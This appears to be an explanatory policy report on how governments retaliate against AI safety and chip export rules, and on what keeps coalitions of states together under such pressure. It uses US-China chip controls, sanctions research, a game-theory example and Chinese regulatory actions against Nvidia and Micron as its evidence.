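# How states retaliate against AI safety rules and how coordination can survive it

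## What are AI safety rules, and how can a state retaliate against them?

Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before they send listed goods or technology abroad. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of firms on its restricted lists, many of them Chinese. Ten days later China announced its own broad controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. By early November both governments had agreed to suspend their measures, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

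An AI safety rule is a law, agreement or licence condition that aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI help or a system that its developers can no longer control. Such rules leave somebody, often abroad, with less money or power. A foreign government that dislikes a rule can retaliate, which means imposing economic or legal harm in response, either to punish the state that wrote the rule or to make that state withdraw it. Economic coercion is a broader term for any economic harm, threatened or real, that one government uses to change another's policy.

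Hardly any known cases of retaliation involve a pure safety rule. Most of the evidence comes from chip controls, digital regulation, tax, shipping and financial sanctions, so any conclusion it supports about AI safety is an inference.

### Three kinds of rule

Some AI safety rules are domestic laws that a state applies to conduct or firms in other countries, which lawyers call extraterritorial. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fines on model developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,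 whichever is higher. Developers can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, but few want to because the market is so large. A developer that wants to stay in the market without complying can ask its own government for help.

Controls on chips and chipmaking tools apply earlier in the supply chain. Training a large AI system takes thousands of specialised chips. These are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a government can count and withhold them in a way it cannot with software. Steering AI development through chips and data centres is called compute governance, and the American controls are the main example. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) traces their recent growth from sweeping restrictions in December 2024 to guidance in May 2026 on advanced chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Washington tightened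 the controls again in November 2026.

These controls serve both safety and strategic rivalry, and the two motives are hard to separate. Park gives the aim as denying China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. His argument combines both motives. Washington also lets China buy the H200, the second-tier AI chip of the American company Nvidia, under licence, and The Next Web described those sales as carrying a 25% "pass-through", the share that the American government takes. A control meant only for safety would be unlikely to include a revenue share. Beijing therefore has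 grounds to treat the chip controls as part of the rivalry, and it might well respond differently to a rule that bound American laboratories just as tightly.

The remaining kind of rule is an agreement between states, which is the least developed kind for AI. Such agreements can range from a promise to talk to a treaty that limits training and includes verification, meaning checks that the parties are keeping their promises, such as inspections or chip monitoring. The case for them is that anyone who slows down alone may fall behind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That worry shrinks if both sides slow down and each believes the other.

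### Who can hurt whom in the chip supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design, and American companies dominate this stage. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large AI systems, and other American companies lead in the software that chip designers use.

Nvidia designs its processors but relies on other companies to manufacture them. A manufacturer prints billions of tiny switches onto a wafer, layer by layer, with lithography machines that project the circuit pattern as light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can produce and steer it. Japan is strong in the neighbouring steps, including making the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafer.

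The fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced processors. A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep up with its calculations. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory, followed by the American firm Micron.

All of this depends on refined minerals, and China dominates their production. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in power electronics and specialised chips. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the motors and magnets of precision machinery, among other things. Ores are found in many places, but refining plants are not as widespread, and a new one takes years to build.

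Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny it to others. On a simple count, the United States and its partners control four of the five, but the United States alone controls only the first. Park's argument starts from the premise that the United States cannot slow China much without the countries that make memory and chipmaking equipment, and that those countries have their own exposure to China. When the United States persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking tools, some officials and executives in Tokyo feared that agreeing would provoke Beijing and harm Japanese firms with many Chinese customers.

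So China can use its market and its cheap, older chips, as well as its minerals, to put pressure on other countries. In the 2025 deal, China promised to let trade resume from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands whose simple parts are used in products worldwide.

Chokepoints also weaken with use. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200 chips while China tried to build its own chip industry, though he added that it was "probably many years behind". He had just defended the controls, so he had a reason to think this. China faces the same risk with its minerals, because each time it interrupts exports, refineries elsewhere look like a better investment.

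### Four forms of retaliation

A government can retaliate by opening an antitrust case against a foreign firm. Its competition authority can investigate the firm, fine it, or delay a merger that needs the authority's approval. China had such cases under way in 2025, and the White House listed as a gain that Beijing would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. The foreign firm bears the cost in fines and lost deals, though it usually did not write the rule that prompted the retaliation.

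A blocking statute forbids firms to comply with another state's extraterritorial rule and often lets those harmed by compliance sue. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, after the US Treasury sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions. A state could use the same mechanism just as well against an AI rule. Companies that do business in both countries would then have to break one law or the other.

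In market exclusion, a state keeps out foreign firms or goods through a ban, a purchasing order, a security review or a prohibitive tariff. In 2025, China added American companies to its "unreliable entity list" of firms it wants to shut out of trade and investment. It also raised tariffs on American chicken, wheat, soybeans, pork and many other farm goods. Market exclusion hurts exporters in the rule-making state, often farmers with no connection to the dispute, and buyers in the excluding state, who lose a supplier.

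A state can also cut off supply by stopping or rationing exports of something the target cannot quickly replace. This first hurts manufacturers in the target country and in third countries that had no part in the dispute, though the exporting state's own producers lose sales too. A cutoff can also continue after a deal to end it. In its 2025 fact sheet, the White House called China's promised general licences for rare earths and other minerals a "de facto removal of controls". Ten months later, it was still working with Beijing to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

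### A contested word

Governments rarely describe their own measures as retaliation. In the 2025 fact sheet, the White House used the word for Chinese steps against American shipping policy, but called the American measures in the same dispute "responsive actions" under Section 301. That section of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs against foreign practices that Washington judges unfair. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American chip controls of December 2024 economic coercion. On that view, China's mineral restrictions were a defence against the controls.

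The United States does the same to Europe. In December 2025, the EU fined the social network X under its law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology platforms, and the US government has threatened tariffs over such penalties. The EU sees this response as punishment for enforcing its own law at home.

A state's motive can be hard to establish, too. In late April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion takeover of the AI start-up Manus, which the companies had already completed. Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) linked the order to China's ambition to develop AI at home, though it could also be read as an answer to the chip controls. Even in the autumn 2025 case, the motive is less clear than the dates suggest. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes China's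 rare-earth controls of that year as an answer to American tariffs, and the deal that suspended them also covered fentanyl, soybeans and port fees. Nobody outside the talks can say what the chip rule alone could have been traded for. The neutral definition of retaliation, harm in answer to a rule, at least leaves open who started the dispute and who was right.

### Where coordination stands in December 2026

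Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they talked about guardrails and Nvidia's chips. The Next Web judged Trump's account of that meeting to be closer to a procedural signal than to AI policy, and noted that chips and rare earths were part of the same negotiations but did not advance together. A Fudan University commentary (2026) was more optimistic, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

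China and the United States reached a more definite arrangement in September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same arrangement but said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that does not appear in the Chinese list. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not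 "drift toward global governance".

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Xi had spoken there the day before in favour of open trade. He named neither Nvidia nor export controls, but an analyst interviewed in *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade* (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026) heard an implied contrast with Washington's restrictive approach. Trump told the leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

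The same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement, guardrails or an incident channel.

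This is far from a regime that retaliation could test. Neither side gives up anything by keeping a promise to talk, so neither has much reason to punish the other over it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the September summit that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump has said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

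Meanwhile, at the September summit, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, to January 2027. AsiaOne expected Trump and Xi to decide its future at a fourth meeting, during the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

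## Why can retaliation break up a coalition that benefits all its members?

Suppose that several governments have agreed to apply the same AI safety rule, that the rule makes each of them better off, and that a powerful state outside the agreement wants it gone. A member will stay in the agreement if

*benefit from the regime − cost of compliance − harm from retaliation + help from partners ≥ what it would get by leaving.*

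A safety rule might lower the chance of catastrophe, but complying with it might reduce chip sales or slow AI development at home. Partners can help through burden sharing, which spreads the losses from retaliation through payments, replacement supplies or market access. A state that leaves the coalition escapes both the retaliation and the burden of compliance. It may also keep some of the safety that the remaining members provide, which makes leaving more attractive. Political scientists call leaving a joint regime defection, and they also use the term for staying in it on paper but no longer applying its rules.

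### A worked example

In a hypothetical regime with *n* members, each member gains 2*n*, so every new member increases the gain for all the others. Complying reduces each member's payoff by 3. A state that leaves gets 0. A hostile state outside the regime can inflict harm totaling 15, either on one country or spread over several.

With five members, each gains 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. Their combined net gain is 35, more than twice the harm the retaliator can do, so the regime looks safe.

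But the retaliator can threaten a single member with the whole 15. Staying would give that member 7 − 15 = −8, so it leaves. The retaliator didn't have to carry out its threat, so it still has all 15 to use against the next member, which now nets only 5 because the regime has shrunk to four. That member leaves too. After four threats, only one state remains, and it gives up without being threatened because it is paying 3 for a benefit of 2. The members have lost a total of 35 without the retaliator doing any damage.

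Now suppose the five members agree to share any damage equally. If the retaliator does 15 of damage to one member, each of the other four pays that member 3. Every member ends up with 7 − 3 = 4, which is better than leaving, so all five stay. Sharing works as long as the members' combined net gain, *n*(2*n* − 3), is at least the 15 of damage.

| Members | Net gain for each | Combined net gain | Left for each after sharing harm of 15 |
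|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 6.5 |

A coalition can withstand retaliation with four members but not with three, however loyal they are to one another. So a regime whose three founding members hope to recruit more is most vulnerable in its first years.

Free riding raises the coalition's minimum size. If a state that leaves still gets benefits worth 4 because its former partners keep restraining themselves, staying is worthwhile only if members end up with at least 4. A coalition of five just meets that threshold, and four members are no longer enough.

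Members may also be tempted not to help. A member that pays its share nets 4, but it would net 5 if it refused, the victim left and the retaliator stopped there. Refusing is a mistake only because the retaliator can then target another member, and the remaining four would have to split the 15 and keep 1.25 each. Whether partners help depends a good deal on whether they expect to be next, which is one reason plans for collective defence against coercion try to settle the payments in advance.

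### Simplifications in the example

Unlike the invented members, real ones are not interchangeable. ASML, a Dutch company, has no rival in the most advanced lithography machines, so the chip controls would lose far more than one member's share of their value if the Netherlands left. A retaliator would look for a member that is both easy to hurt and hard to replace.

Governments also answer to particular groups at home, and retaliation usually hits some much harder than others. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) describes how industries that trade with the sanctioned country press their own government to give up the sanctions, and how their case gets stronger the longer the sanctions fail. If the losers are better organised than the winners, a government could leave a regime that benefits the country as a whole. Outside pressure can also have the opposite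 effect. Johan Galtung's 1967 study of Rhodesia (recounted in Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox*, 1999) found that shared sacrifice under sanctions brought citizens closer to their government.

The example assumes that retaliation doesn't hurt the retaliator, but real cutoffs and tariffs also hurt the state that imposes them. If the members know that carrying out the threat would hurt that state more than the safety rule does, they can refuse to give in, but they usually have to guess whether it would.

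Member states also have to guess at the benefit. An AI safety rule reduces the chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway, while lost exports show up in the next quarter's figures. That probably makes safety regimes more fragile than the example suggests.

### Where the power to retaliate comes from

The classic account is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which argued that great powers could use trade to extract concessions from weaker states. His main case was Nazi Germany, which had deliberately made its eastern European neighbours dependent on it. In Hirschman's account, a country's vulnerability depends on how concentrated its trade is. A country that sells most of its exports to one buyer has a lot to lose if that buyer turns hostile, while the buyer may lose little.

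Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument in 2019 from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. Payments, data and components often pass through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut off people and firms far away, including some that trade little with that state directly. They called this "weaponized interdependence".

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a formal model. A dominant country threatens to withdraw something that others need unless they do what it wants. The target complies only while complying harms it less than losing access would. This limit on the coercer's power is the same condition that determines whether a country stays in a regime.

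The model's most useful result for a coalition is that a state's power rises steeply as its control of an input becomes complete. A state that controls 95% of a supply has much more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% left outside its control gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. A target may therefore be able to remove much of a retaliator's leverage by diversifying a little at the right chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues estimate that financial services are an important source of American power today, and that the American-aligned group of countries often controls more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services that a target uses. They estimate that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

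Countries that expect coercion protect themselves by subsidising home suppliers or restricting foreign ones. Each country ignores how its withdrawal affects the others, so together they give up too much of the gain from trade. In the simplest version of the model, which deals with payment systems, every country cuts itself off completely, and all end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor protection against it. The dominant country loses too, because its power depends on others using its network. It can do better by binding itself to rules that limit its threats.

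This argument is theoretical, supported by estimates of which states could hurt which others, and it does not establish how much coercion has contributed to today's fragmentation. It applies to both the members of a chip-control coalition and their opponents. China's effort to build its own chip industry, for example, can be read as the same kind of self-protection.

### What holds partners together

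A member that leaves a regime makes it less valuable to those who remain, but has no reason to take their loss into account. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) analyses the same problem among firms. Suppose the United States wants a small European country to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the equipment is more useful the more firms adopt it. If the United States threatens the firms one at a time, each considers only its own costs. Each firm that gives in makes the equipment less attractive to the others, so the next firm is easier to pressure. A national government would take the effects on other firms into account and resist harder.

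The coalition in the worked example unravels in the same way, with states in place of the firms and the coalition in place of the government. Unity also has a drawback. When a government bargains for the whole country, a coercer can use its power over one industry to change the behaviour of another. Similarly, if a coalition negotiates as one, a coercer could threaten German cars to change a Dutch rule on chip machines.

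Research on sanctions coalitions offers the closest historical evidence, since these are also groups of states that accept losses to deny something to another state. *Coercive cooperation* (Martin, 1992) examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and four in detail, including the high-technology restrictions on the Soviet Union that Western states coordinated through a committee called CoCom. Partners joined when they believed the leading state's commitment, mainly because an international institution was involved and the leader was willing to bear heavy costs itself. Martin emphasises that leading states often secured cooperation through threats and promises, not just friendly persuasion. A safety coalition may therefore contain members who joined under pressure and would be glad of a reason to leave.

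Martin also described a contagion effect, in which each state gains more from taking part when more states do. The 2*n* in the example has the same property. This effect helps a coalition form quickly, but it can also make it collapse quickly. Drezner's 2000 article illustrates the collapse with the American grain embargo of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, the other main exporters, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina, promised to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet Union made leaving more profitable, without punishing any member, by offering Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina dropped out, followed by Australia and then Canada. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

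To see whether this was typical, Drezner analysed 110 sanctions cases from before 1991. When partners cooperated without the backing of an international organisation, they won smaller concessions than states that acted alone. When an organisation backed them, more cooperation went with larger concessions. Smuggling does not seem to explain the difference, because in cases with a lot of cooperation the sanctions cost the target similar shares of its national income, about 3.3% without an organisation and 3.7% with one. Drezner argues that targets expect loose coalitions to fall apart and wait for them to do so.

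Organisations help by compensating wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. They also reassure each government that the others are holding firm, and give it a justification to offer its own lobbies. In Drezner's account, punishing members that have left does little to help, because it only adds to the losses of those that stayed.

The evidence that institutions help is stronger than the evidence that loose coalitions do harm. Only 24 of Drezner's cases had an organisation's support, and organisations may choose to back coalitions that were sturdier to begin with. But *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar result with newer data. It tested 18 factors proposed in earlier studies by running a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only severe costs to the target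 and the involvement of an international institution were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions. Having several sanctioning states did not by itself make a consistent difference.

### Allies may be easier to coerce than rivals

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* compares two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its national income, but it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States put far milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees over settlements in the occupied territories. After an election, a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements.

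Drezner explains the difference by how much future conflict each side expects. A state that expects many more conflicts with its opponent worries that giving in now will invite further demands, so it holds out even when doing so causes it great harm. An ally has less reason to worry about this and considers mainly the immediate harm. Rivals therefore threaten each other often but gain little, while threats between allies are rarer and more productive. If this is right, an American threat might win more concessions from a European government than an equally harmful Chinese one.

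Some statistical studies have found that allies concede more, and others that they concede less. In the regressions that Bapat and colleagues ran, neither alliance nor rivalry had a consistent effect. The two cases also differ in that Israel's voters had replaced the government that refused to yield, which Iraq's voters had no chance to do.

### How often coercion works

In the worked example, the retaliator gets everything it wants without carrying out a threat. A historian who counted acts of retaliation would find none, and might conclude that the five governments had lost interest in their rule.

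Drezner (2003) describes a selection effect in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede as soon as it is threatened. Governments therefore mostly end up imposing sanctions when the target has already decided to resist or the two sides have misjudged each other. If both sides were fully informed and able to compromise, the theory predicts that every threat would succeed and no one would impose sanctions.

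For years the standard data came from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who collected 116 sanctions cases up to 1990 and judged about 34% of them successful. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases, disputed many of those judgements, and accepted only 5% as successes. Both figures are based almost entirely on sanctions that governments imposed. Drezner's 2003 article points out that only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer and colleagues rated four of those five as complete successes. Drezner then studied American threats over trade, labour standards and environmental rules, where threats are easier to observe. A significant number of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and those produced larger concessions. Such disputes are closer to a conflict over AI regulation than most wartime embargoes are.

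*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset of 1,412 cases, which includes threats from the start. Researchers searched newspapers and news digests for possible cases and summarized each one for coders to classify. In 567 cases, or 40%, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed any.

The success rate of coercion depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes and whether cases with unknown outcomes are included. The target gave in at least partly in 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as well raises these rates to 41% and 56%. Neither definition of success is obviously right. The coercing state normally gives something up in a settlement too, but a state that opposes a safety rule still wins if the rule is negotiated down to half its strength.

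The coders often disagreed about how much each side had achieved, but they generally agreed on which side had done better. For example, one coder might give the two sides 8 and 6 out of 10, while another gave them 4 and 3.

On the broader definition, 45% of the successes came before governments imposed any sanctions. That is a large share, but the theory predicts that most successes should come at the threat stage. On the same definition, 46% of the cases that ended without sanctions were successes, against 37% of those in which governments imposed them. Morgan and colleagues also found that coalitions succeeded more often than single states, at 51% against 31% on the strict definition. This is only partial evidence against Drezner's warning about cooperation, because the coalition figure combines loose coalitions with those backed by an organisation.

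Nearly half of the 1,412 cases are ordinary trade disputes, and no dataset separates out retaliation against safety rules. This one also relies on threats that reached the press. It misses private threats that worked and private threats that the sender dropped after the target ignored them, so the true success rate could be higher or lower. If a ministry shelved a draft AI rule after a private warning from abroad, a newspaper search would probably not find it.

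## How does China use competition law and security reviews against foreign chip firms?

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), can delay a merger or investigate a company without mentioning any foreign government's policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees data security, can do much the same by reviewing a product. In *China's sanctions gambit*, Bohman, Wong and Ferguson (2025) call such steps informal sanctions, because Beijing gives another reason for them or denies involvement. Their database covers more than 200 Chinese sanctions since 2010. Formal sanctions, which Beijing openly links to political or security goals, appear to have overtaken informal ones in 2023, but China used both in the 2025 trade war.

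### How a merger approval becomes leverage

Companies with a major presence in China need SAMR's approval to merge (Fortune, 2024), even if both are foreign. SAMR can approve the merger, block it, or approve it with conditions on how the merged company behaves, and those conditions can last for years. If SAMR later finds that the company broke them, it can order changes to the business and impose a fine. Since 2022, the usual maximum fine has been 10% of the previous year's sales if the merger harms competition.

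A fine may matter less to a large chip company than restrictions on its business. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong was $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). If SAMR counted only those sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or six days of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia also lists the possibility of orders restricting its networking business, which could cost it much more, since that business had worldwide revenue of $31.4 billion.

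SAMR has even more leverage before a merger closes, because a deal can collapse if SAMR doesn't rule before the contract's deadline. In 2016 the American chip designer Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, for a price that eventually reached $44 billion. By early 2018 every other required regulator had approved the deal. SAMR still hadn't ruled when the contract's deadline passed on 25 July 2018, less than three weeks after the first American tariffs of the trade war took effect. Qualcomm dropped the deal and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

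Beijing denied any connection with the trade dispute. But in December 2018, the White House said Xi Jinping was open to approving the deal if the companies proposed it again. Qualcomm declined. If the White House account is accurate, Xi was offering a competition ruling as part of a trade negotiation.

### The Nvidia case

Nvidia's case began with its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking technology lets thousands of processors work together. SAMR approved the purchase in April 2020, three months after China and the United States had signed a trade deal. It attached seven conditions and kept two of them secret. According to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026), the main public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals'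 hardware.

The United States made the first of these conditions hard to meet in August 2022, when it began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and SAMR took no public action for more than two years. On 2 December 2024, the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and restricted 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. A week later, SAMR announced that it was investigating Nvidia for possible breaches of competition law and of the Mellanox conditions.

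On 12 September 2025 the United States added another 23 Chinese companies and institutions to its restricted list. SAMR published its preliminary finding three days later, while trade negotiators from the two countries were meeting in Madrid. It found that Nvidia had broken the law and the conditions, and said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties, as JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) reported. SAMR's announcement gave almost no reasoning. According to Nvidia's annual report, the regulator objected that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering China "degraded products" to comply with American export controls.

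Nvidia's case is still open, although China promised in the November 2025 deal to end such investigations. Nvidia (2026) still warned investors about possible penalties in its August quarterly filing, and SAMR had published no final decision by early December. Since April 2026, Nvidia has had the right to ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until SAMR formally does so.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, also alleged on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology out of the United States to get the Mellanox purchase approved. He said the company's top lawyer had disclosed this in a closed-door interview. Moolenaar did not name the technology, Nvidia declined to comment, and it is unclear whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If the allegation is true, China may have used the merger review to keep the technology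 beyond the reach of American export controls, two years before the main controls existed.

### Security reviews and purchasing orders

China can conduct a security review even when there is no merger. Chinese law lets the Cyberspace Administration examine equipment that operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as telecoms networks and banks, want to buy. The agency doesn't have to publish its technical evidence, so a foreign supplier has little to argue against.

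The American memory maker Micron was the first foreign chip company to go through such a review. The Cyberspace Administration announced the review on 31 March 2023, the day Japan published its plan to restrict exports of chipmaking tools. The United States had introduced sweeping chip controls the previous October and restricted Micron's Chinese rival YMTC in December. On 21 May the Cyberspace Administration said, without giving details, that Micron's products posed serious security risks, and told infrastructure operators to stop buying them.

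Micron told investors that this put about half of its sales to companies based in China at risk, equal to a low-double-digit percentage of its total revenue. Its revenue that year was $15.5 billion, so the sales at risk were probably worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. By October 2025, Micron was reportedly preparing to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. American officials reportedly asked Seoul to discourage the two companies from filling the gap. An ally that takes over the victim's customers profits from its partner's loss instead of sharing the burden, and it reduces the economic harm that the retaliating state does to itself.

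China has put pressure on Nvidia's sales in less formal ways. According to the annual report, the government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data centre products, including those designed to comply with American export controls. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for the processors in new and renovated data centres. Nvidia worries that China could apply these standards in a way that excludes Nvidia's chips even if the United States relaxes its controls.

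### The dispute over "backdoors" in the H20

The H20 was one of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in it, hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. The agency cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in advanced chips, and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

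In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Eight days before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring the same idea. Location verification was meant to detect smuggling, since an exporter can't normally tell whether a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre has ended up in China.

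In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

*d = c × t / 2,*

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out all of mainland China. A late reply proves little, because a slow network could also have caused it. The method needs no satellite positioning and no ability to switch the chip off.

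Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and the Cyberspace Administration published no technical evidence that they did. The H20 was on sale before Cotton introduced the bill, and a location check would have had little obvious use in a chip that the United States was willing to license for sale to China.

But the concern had some basis. A Chinese bank or ministry that runs its AI on American chips depends on a company that must obey American law, and no buyer can easily inspect billions of transistors for a hidden function. Nvidia argues that government mandates for tracking, or for throttling that could disable a chip, "could introduce system vulnerabilities". It has a commercial reason to oppose such mandates, but the technical point is still valid. The United States also restricts Chinese technology in internet-connected cars, partly because it fears foreign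 surveillance and remote interference.

This is the most direct evidence so far of a state resisting a mechanism for compute governance. Nvidia's annual report says that China's public questions followed the American proposals and discouraged customers from buying the H20. The bill therefore cost an American company sales even though it had not become law. A government that wants location checks to support a safety agreement should expect similar suspicion if only one side designs and controls them. China might respond differently to a system that its own engineers could inspect and that applied equally to American data centres, but nobody has tested this.

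### What the pressure cost Nvidia

The American and Chinese governments both reduced Nvidia's sales in China, and their effects are hard to separate. Chinese customers provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9% the year after. Had the share stayed at 19%, revenue from China would have been nearly $22 billion higher, but this overstates the loss because the share would have fallen anyway as American companies bought far more chips.

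The US government caused the first large loss when it began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Beijing is more responsible for the later losses. From August 2025 Washington licensed some H20 sales again, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million under those licences, less than 1% of what it could have sold in the quarter when the restriction began. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, at first attributed the lack of large orders to "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). But by August 2026 Nvidia was telling investors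 that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

The same thing happened with the more powerful H200, which Washington began licensing for specific Chinese customers in February 2026. Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion, and by July it had made only a fraction of the permitted shipments. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but in November about 600,000 of the chips were being held in Hong Kong. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Buyers may not have been free to order, which could explain the weak Chinese orders Bessent remarked on.

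On 17 November, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she gave no reason. Chinese pressure may not have been the cause. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the previous week.

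### Was it retaliation?

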